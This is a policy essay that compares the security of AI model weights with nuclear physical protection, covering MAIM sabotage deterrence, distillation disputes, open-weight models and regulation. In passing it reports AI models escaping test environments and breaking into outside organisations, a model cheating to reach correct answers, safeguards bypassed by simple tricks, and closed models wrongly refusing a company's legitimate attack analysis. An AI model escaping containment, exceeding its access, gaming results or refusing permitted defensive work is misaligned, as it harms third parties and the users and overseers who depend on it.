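Hendrycks and colleagues treat rival governments as potential saboteurs as well as thieves. Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If a government seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, and they want to turn that expectation into a stable form of deterrence.

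Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the case for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A government with sole control of superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on its promise not to use them. A small lead might also become decisive if AI systems began designing their successors without human help, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". But rivals can interfere, because frontier models need large data centres that are hard to hide and chips from a fragile supply chain, and most developers have weak security. A government that knows its rivals can and will disrupt a bid for sole control has a reason not to make one.

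The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a rival's AI project before it produced superintelligence, rather than retaliate after an attack. The disruption could escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, put data centres away from cities, and develop ways to verify what rivals are doing. They also advise against hardening data centres so thoroughly that a rival concludes it must attack early.

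MAIM conflicts directly with nuclear security. The amended Convention requires states to protect facilities against sabotage and to punish saboteurs. Under MAIM, governments would have to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, at least by one another. Tampering with a model would be one of the milder forms of that sabotage.

### Would the threat work?

A government can respond sensibly to a rival's project only if it knows what the project is for. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a better algorithm can matter as much as they do. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model it had developed far more cheaply than leading American ones. A government might overlook such a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary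 data centre for a bid for dominance.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one in a hundred of a rival's projects is a real bid for dominance, and analysts recognise 90 per cent of these but also raise the alarm over 5 per cent of the harmless projects. For every 1,000 projects, they would raise nine correct alarms and about fifty false ones, so about 15 per cent of alarms would be correct. If the rival improved its secrecy and analysts recognised only half of the real bids, the figure would fall to about 9 per cent. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project, but if it waited for certainty, it might be too late to stop a real bid.

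Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve that information. Their point is fair, but it depends heavily on verification measures that governments have not yet adopted. Until they do, a policy of attacking threatening projects makes each false alarm more dangerous.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a different objection. A government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, and successful sabotage could do no worse to it. If sabotage succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a government that carries on has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be limited to the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems do all the research. A government could then give up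 those methods and keep the rest of its programme, which is much better for it than stopping altogether. This works only if outsiders can tell which methods the government is using, so the problem of observation remains.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also doubts that sabotage can reliably stop progress, and finds the limits that would trigger it unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can deter without an exact limit. They cite the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though the United States has never said exactly what would make it retaliate. But there may be other reasons why no attack has succeeded, and one case does not show how the same vagueness would work between governments that each feared losing everything within months.

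David Abecassis objects that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Peter Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether China or the United States could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, governments have less reason to threaten sabotage.

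Hendrycks and Khoja's most convincing claim is that governments will be tempted to sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone recommends it. It is much less certain that announcing the threat would make the situation stable.

### Attacks that nuclear security did not prevent

States have sabotaged nuclear sites for decades, both secretly and openly. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium, while sending operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. The control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a portable drive, perhaps without knowing it. Most specialists, including Brundage, attribute the attack to Israel and the United States,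 though neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

The Convention was not a legal obstacle, because its provisions on sabotaging a facility took effect only in 2016. Even now, wrecking centrifuges may not count as sabotage unless the damage creates a danger from radiation. The Convention does not cover open attacks by armed forces in an armed conflict, though other law still applies to them.

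Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 after fighting that started a fire on the site. In June 2025 Israel bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites. The United States then bombed Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan with missiles. Russia, Israel and the United States were all parties to the Convention and its Amendment. Guards and fences could not stop an air force, and no design basis threat would have required operators to defend against one.

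The strikes on Iran also made ordinary nuclear security harder to judge. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than fifty times the Category I threshold. In the months afterwards, inspectors could not establish where all of it was. When a government bombs another state's nuclear store to stop it from making a weapon, outsiders may no longer be able to tell whether the material is safe from thieves.

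Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal, MAIM, with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. After Stuxnet, Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on to enrich far more uranium, so the sabotage delayed the programme without deterring Iran. But Iran could not sabotage an American programme in return, whereas MAIM assumes that both sides can. The case is therefore evidence that sabotage may have to be repeated and may lead to open attack, but it is weaker evidence that deterrence between equals would fail.

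Other agreements can restrain states where nuclear security does not. India and Pakistan signed a pact in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. They did this without trusting each other or letting each other inspect the sites. The United States and China could make a similar promise about data centres, but it would conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on each country keeping the option to attack the other's data centres.

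### Can governments forbid sabotage and threaten it?

Governments cooperate to protect nuclear facilities from thieves and terrorists while keeping the option of attacking a rival's facilities. An AI treaty could similarly make individuals liable for stealing or corrupting model weights without covering the same acts by governments. The harder practical problem is that a measure that keeps out criminals may also prevent the sabotage or observation on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends.

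| Security measure | Effect on thieves and insiders | Effect on MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Makes copying weights slow | Little, because a rival can still attack the data centre |
| Digital fingerprints of weights | Reveals tampering | Makes secret sabotage harder |
| Vetting and two-person rule | Makes bribery less useful | Makes it harder to place a spy who could give warning |
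| Underground data centre | Adds some physical protection | Makes a physical attack harder |

Limits on network traffic cause the least conflict, because a government could use them to protect its weights against copying and still leave the building exposed to a missile. Checks on staff cause more, because a spy sent to warn of a bid for superintelligence may need the same access as one sent to steal the model. A security team that catches a spy can't tell which kind it has caught and has no reason to let either stay.

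Verification could reduce governments' need to spy on each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it, and that governments could increase both abilities. If governments agreed to inspections that showed how a data centre was being used without exposing the weights, developers could keep spies out and rivals would still have some warning. The inspections would have to cover governments' own activities, so they would be closer to safeguards than to nuclear security.

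Protection strong enough to stop states would create another danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles, which would make it much less stable. A developer that reached SL5 would take away many of its rivals' less violent options. Governments that rely on MAIM therefore have a reason to stop short of that level, even though it offers the best protection against theft.

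They might try to settle on defences that keep out criminals but not intelligence services. This gap exists today partly because states can afford far better hackers, but it may not last. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment by finding flaws that the company had not known about. As more people gain access to models with such skills, criminals will more easily find a weakness left in place for a foreign government. Developers would then need stronger protection against ordinary thieves, regardless of the effect on deterrence.

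## Copying, distillation and open release: how weights differ from nuclear material

Nuclear security relies on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. A stolen container leaves a gap on the shelf, the thief has to carry it away, and its radiation may set off an alarm. Model weights have almost none of these properties, so the assumption that they can be guarded the same way needs to be checked one property at a time.

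| Nuclear material | Model weights | Nuclear measure affected | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theft leaves less in the store | The original stays where it was | Material accounting | Records of who opened or copied the files |
| Police can take it back | Nobody can show that every copy is gone | Recovery | Hardware that unlocks weights only on approved machines |
| Somebody has to carry it, and it is radioactive | A thief can send it over a network | Detection at exits and borders | Limits on outgoing traffic |
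| Its composition gives clues to its origin | Ordinary copies are identical | Forensics | Hidden marks that differ between copies |
| It stays useful for decades | Free models may match it within months | Long-term guarding | None |

### Replacing the missing tools

An access log can serve some of the same purposes as an inventory of nuclear material. Suppose managers approved twelve copies of a model last month, but the storage system recorded thirteen. This discrepancy is easier to interpret than a small shortfall of uranium, because counting copies doesn't involve the kind of measurement error that hid the thefts at Luch. But the log covers only what passes through the system. If a thief removed a disk, copied a forgotten backup or edited the log, it would still show only the twelve approved copies.

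Somebody also has to read the log. In 2026 Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into real organisations during faulty tests. In that time, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second of outgoing traffic could copy the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example almost five times.

Recovery is harder to replace. When police seize stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it, but when they seize a hard drive of stolen weights, they can't know whether other copies exist. The best substitute is to make stolen copies useless by storing the weights only in encrypted form. Before a computer can run the model, a chip inside it produces a signed statement identifying the machine and the software it is running, a step known as attestation. A server checks this statement against a list of approved machines and releases the decryption key only if it matches. The chip then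 decrypts the weights in memory that other software on the machine cannot read.

Encryption also means the developer has to guard the key, which could be only 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop it from being stolen. A thief would still need the encrypted files, but the key must never leave the protected hardware in readable form. If the weights get out unencrypted even once, attestation can't recover them.

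Such hardware does not yet work for the largest models, as Brundage noted, and there is little evidence that it would stop a determined thief. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked areas for further work by importance, placing the protection of weights and other components during use fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also recommends attestation and protected memory, but it is a policy argument and not a test of the hardware.

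The border detection used for nuclear material has no good equivalent for model weights. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the materials for nuclear weapons have distinctive signatures, and that inspectors can find tiny traces of them. An encrypted model looks much like any other encrypted file. A developer can limit the traffic leaving its own network, but once the files are on the public internet, there is no checkpoint where a customs officer could recognise them.

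Marking each copy of a model's weights could serve some of the purpose of nuclear forensics, in which specialists study the composition of seized material to find out where it came from. A developer could choose 40 of the weights and move each slightly up or down, in a different pattern for every copy. That allows about a trillion patterns (2^40), so the pattern in a leaked file would identify the copy it came from. The digital fingerprints described earlier show only whether a file has changed.

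A thief might erase the marks by storing the weights less precisely or training the model a little further. Someone with two copies could compare them and find many of the altered weights. Developers would therefore need sturdier marks, and even a perfect mark would only identify the source of a leak. Gomes similarly says that marks in a model's outputs may help trace misuse but can't prevent it.

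Nuclear material can also be hard to count or recover. Smirnov's plant did not notice its losses, and the material is still missing in most of the transport thefts reported to the IAEA. But a failure in nuclear security usually results in the loss of a limited quantity, while a single unencrypted copy of a model can be duplicated for everyone who wants one. Developers therefore have to rely much more on preventing the first theft.

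### How answers can carry a model out of the building

Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The rival sends the model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the model also shows its reasoning, the rival can train on that too. The copy is not exact, and the rival still needs its own model to train, but the rival avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

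Developers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They object when a competitor distills their models against their terms of service, especially through false accounts. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

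Guarding the weights file does not stop distillation, which uses only the answers the developer sells. Assuming the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 words each, they would fill about 96 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the size of the 2-terabyte model. Even a connection limited to 10 megabits a second could carry them in about 21 hours. Encryption and the two-person rule would not help either, because distillation does not require access to the weights.

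The nearest parallel to distillation in the Convention on physical protection is obtaining nuclear material by fraud. The parallel is inexact because a nuclear operator would notice the missing uranium, whereas a developer receives payment for each answer and still has the model.

### The disputes of 2026

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives dated 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic published its own allegations eleven days later. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic also said that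 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers and had counted 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a trade report. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

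On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which supported the developers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They described a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide their country of origin. They also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

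The published evidence for that last claim is thin. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not show how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a tiny part of the text that trains a frontier model, but a few good examples can matter more than a large amount of ordinary text, and DeepSeek may have queried other companies' models as well. The advisory also lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, though this mistake does not refute the wider accusation.

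The accused companies have said little in response. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when CNN reported on the dispute (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*), and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the Americans want to "kick away the ladder". Computer Weekly reports that many people accuse the same American developers of training on other people's work without permission.

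Tian is right that the method is common, but this does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The countercharge about training data has some moral force but less bearing on security, because a model that can help attack a hospital is no safer if its original developer also took data it should not have.

Developers can make distillation harder but cannot rule it out. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities and watching for accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Developers can also show less detailed reasoning, or secretly route suspected users to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer suspected by mistake would then be paying for answers that the developer had deliberately made worse. The only sure defence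 is not to offer the model to the public, which few companies would accept for long.

### If a similar model will soon be free

A stolen model loses much of its special value once somebody publishes the weights of an equally good one, whereas uranium stolen today would still be useful to a bomb-maker in fifty years. Critics of heavy spending on weight security can therefore argue that a developer would be paying for guards and vetting, and slowing its research, to protect a secret that will last a few months.

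The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. It added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are.

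Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made the objection more pressing. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights. CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September and Anthropic's on 29 September.

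*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and considered too dangerous for general release. In one test, the models had to build complete attacks on the Chrome web browser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. The difference could be due to chance. In a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent, while two other leading open models never succeeded. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attempts.

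Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and that the security company Irregular found it could carry out multistage attacks. Irregular works for frontier developers, so it is not wholly neutral either. Still, Z.ai's own warning in August makes it difficult to dismiss the findings as a rival's propaganda.

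#### What five months can buy

The usual reply is that a delay of a few months is worth having if people use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Suppose, for illustration, that software companies fix a fifth of the remaining flaws every month. About 11 per cent would be left after ten months and 33 per cent after five, so halving the delay would triple the number of flaws still open when the free model arrived. If somebody had stolen and published Mythos Preview on the first day, all of the flaws would have been open.

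A delay is also worth more when the model's abilities are more dangerous. If misuse of a model would cause an expected $10 million of damage a month, keeping it from criminals for five months saves $50 million. At $2 billion a month, the same delay saves $10 billion. This is a good reason to concentrate security on a few models instead of treating every set of weights as Category I material. Delay helps most with software flaws, which companies can fix one by one. For biological weapons, five months would probably be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, although fewer people would have the means to attempt an attack during that time.

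If rivals catch up partly by distilling or stealing models, better security will lengthen the lag. The published figures may also understate what a thief would gain, because they measure the lag from a model's release. A thief who took the weights while the developer was still testing them would have a longer lead over the open models.

Open release has benefits that a longer delay would postpone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models such as Claude refused to help the company analyse the attack because they misclassified its requests as attempted attacks. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive,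 Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

Both sides have a point, because the same download can help a hospital's security team and the gang attacking it. The letter is a reason to be careful about banning open models, but not a reason for a developer to guard its unpublished weights less carefully, since it can give defenders early access only if it controls who gets the model first.

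### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model for AI. They argue that governments can control who gets nuclear weapons because the weapons require special materials, whereas AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses, and is difficult or impossible to contain. Writing in 2023, they also found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They prefer other models, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines.

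AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar case in more economic terms. The nuclear non-proliferation system works as an export cartel, in which suppliers control an ingredient that others can't get without them. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon also transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

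Most of these arguments are strong, but they concern the spread of a technology to other countries. Physical protection has the narrower aim of preventing theft and sabotage. A bank can guard its vault even though money has many uses and other banks have plenty of it, and a developer can guard its weights even if a rival will train a similar model next year. The case for protection also depends little on whether AI threatens human survival, because a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals is worth protecting even if it could never do anything worse.

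Other differences do count against physical protection. Copying makes recovery almost hopeless, and stolen weights are hard to find because they have no physical signature. The value of weights also varies gradually, so there is no natural place to draw the line between categories. Today's most dangerous model may be ordinary within a year, so a graded approach would need to revise its categories continually, and sometimes downwards.

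The AI Frontiers article recommends alternatives that are closer to nuclear security than its title suggests. It proposes international standards that national institutions would apply, following the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection work in much the same way.

### Computers as a partial bottleneck

Weights are useless without computers, which are physical objects that people can count, sell and guard. Tom's Hardware estimates that running GLM-5.3 at a reasonable speed would take a system with eight Nvidia H200 chips, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting the chips would cost about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost about $8,400. An organised group would probably pay less, because the same chips can usually work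 on many requests at once.

Those prices would deter a teenager but not a criminal syndicate. The bottleneck is more serious for a thief who wants to run a model at large scale. Renting a thousand such groups of chips would cost about $730,000 a day, and the rental company might well ask why a new customer needed 8,000 chips. Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

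The computing bottleneck differs from the one for uranium in two ways. A thief can rent chips in another country without carrying anything across a border, and the bottleneck loosens quickly. According to figures that Gomes cites, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and people can already run smaller open models on their own computers. Even at the slowest of those rates, a job that costs $8,400 today would cost about $930 in a year. Limited access to computers can delay a thief who has just stolen a very large model, but like secrecy about the weights, it will not keep the model out of reach permanently.

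## What a weight-security regime would contain, and what exists already

Nuclear security combines a legal duty on each state, standards that get stricter as the danger increases, criminal law, advisory visits, reports of lost material, and promises between leaders. By December 2026 governments and AI developers had some version of most of these for model weights, although nobody had designed them to work together. The largest gap is in advisory visits, because no international body offers developers anything like an IPPAS mission.

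### Who has to protect the weights?

No treaty requires governments to make their developers protect weights. The European Union has the broadest law. Under its AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model creates "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains. The duty also covers American and Chinese companies that offer such a model in Europe. This goes further than nuclear law, because the European Commission can question a developer in California without the US government's approval, while the IAEA can send a security team to a reactor only if the government there invites it.

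Zhang Ying (2026) points out on the Chinese site Huxiu that the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. A theft of weights in that period would do the most damage because it gives the thief the longest lead. A developer that used its best model only internally might never come under the duty. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act covers the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during testing, but a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market.

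California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They can leave out details to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest defences and maintaining them.

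Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this and prefers New York's RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York later amended the act to follow California's more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further in one respect. Its SB 315 covers a model's development as well as its release, and from 2028 it will require developers to have annual outside audits. The main new federal measure of 2026 was a voluntary accord.

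### A standard with a minimum attacker

The most detailed official standard is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done so. An unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), reproduces the final text.

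Each company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences should stop. As under RAND's levels, the operator writes its own design basis threat, but the Code sets a minimum. The company has to plan for the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have the infrastructure for a major attack but no access to the target. At €12,000 a month each, ten specialists would use up that budget in about eight months, so the budget is consistent with the duration. But it is small for a target that may have cost hundreds of millions to train, since thieves who expected to sell the weights for €20 million could afford to spend far more than €1 million. The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence services, but the Code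 does not describe how strong they would be.

The Code is better on insiders. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile acts by employees and AI models, as well as accidental leaks. Companies have to check the backgrounds of anyone who might reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and run models inside sealed-off software environments. They also have to check training data for signs of tampering, a step that RAND's 2024 framework left out.

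Several other measures have close nuclear equivalents. A company keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, much as a reactor operator keeps accounts of its uranium. At least every six months, it reviews who and what is allowed to access the weights. It also encrypts them in storage and in transit, and limits how fast data can leave through any software connected to them. If a listed measure doesn't suit its systems, the company can use another that achieves the same purpose. This flexibility is sensible for such a fast-changing technology, but it means an outsider can't judge compliance just by checking measures off a list.

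The Code also has a crude way to grade models downwards, which is to exempt a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, every closed model that was plainly weaker became exempt. The rule saves companies from spending money on secrets that no longer matter, but it works badly when abilities are uneven. Suppose a closed model is worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at designing viruses. The commitment refers only to "capabilities" and does not explain how to compare the two, so a company that averaged them could leave the more dangerous ability unprotected.

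Outside Europe, companies mostly decide for themselves how much protection their models need. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, and its third or fourth for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Companies can also loosen their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reactor operator can't loosen the terms of its own licence. Britain has a voluntary code, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is meant to become the basis of a global standard. It recommends only "proportionate protection" for weights, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum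 expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

### Punishing thieves and reporting thefts

Criminal law needs the least new work, because most countries with AI developers already punish hacking and the theft of trade secrets. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, covers part of the problem internationally. It obliges its parties to punish people who break into computers or alter data without permission, and allows them to use it as a basis for extradition. The United States and most of Europe belong to it, but China and Russia do not, so a thief could still flee to one of them. The treaty is also less useful against an employee who copies files he had permission to open, as happened with Google's chip designs.

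Rules on reporting a theft differ widely. Under the European code, a company must tell the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious security breach, which includes the theft of its weights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter. In California, developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a gang stole a model in January and first hurt somebody with it in June, the developer would have no duty under that definition to report the theft until June, though a warning would have been most useful before then.

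Reporting to a regulator seems to work when a company cooperates. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before making the attacks public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Other developers also need to know about such attacks, since they may have the same weakness. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked systems for sharing information about threats and incidents among companies and governments as the second most important task in the field, behind a strategy to deter theft by states.

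### Promises from companies and presidents

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights against cyberattacks and insiders. They included the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, so the promise covered companies on both sides of the main rivalry in AI, between the United States and China. The companies did not specify how much protection would be enough, and no outside body checks whether they have kept the promise.

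The White House accord of 29 September 2026 resembles a nuclear summit more closely, because a president stood beside the people making the promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. An auditor could greatly improve weight security if the companies let it test their defences, but could add very little by only reading their policies.

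Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other that somebody had stolen a dangerous model, but not to check how well the other's developers guard their weights.

### What Europe has asked so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

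The European Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th. One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing the model, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. A separate set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

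The requests are only a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)), and in October the Commission was still reading the replies. Each reply is the developer's own account of its defences. The Commission can later test a model, but this would show what the model can do, not how well its files are guarded. It also has few people for the work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's staff dealt with AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, from whom it may learn more about neglected alarms than from formal replies.

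Even a small chance of a fine could change a developer's decision. In the earlier invented example, a company would not spend $100 million on controls that reduced its expected losses by only $40 million. If the company has a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, and a 10 per cent chance of paying it would add $60 million in expected losses, enough to match the cost of the controls. Whether the real chance is close to 10 per cent depends on whether the Commission can tell when a developer's security is weaker than the developer says.

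### An invented visit to a developer

A visit could supply some of that knowledge. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a government invites six foreign experts to spend two weeks with a frontier developer. They first compare the company's rules with a published list of controls, such as RAND's, which includes encrypting the weights and giving access only to people whose jobs require it. Reading the rules takes a day, and the experts spend the rest of the visit checking whether staff follow them.

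The rules allow 40 people to reach the weights directly, but the access list contains 46 accounts, six of which belong to people who have changed jobs. The rules also require two people to approve every copy. The company made 400 copies last year, and the experts check the approval records for 30 of them, chosen at random. If one record in ten were faulty, a sample of 30 would include at least one faulty record about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). They find one, in which an engineer approved his own request through a second account. One fault in 30 suggests a rate of about 3 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17 per cent.

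Finally, the experts question an outside firm that the developer hired to imitate a criminal gang. The firm made 60 attempts to reach the weights and failed every time. If the attempts were independent, the firm's methods are unlikely to have a success rate above 5 per cent (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05).

| Evidence | What the experts can see | What they can claim in public |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | The full text | Which rules the company has |
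| Access list | Accounts, compared with staff records | That outdated accounts existed and the company closed them |
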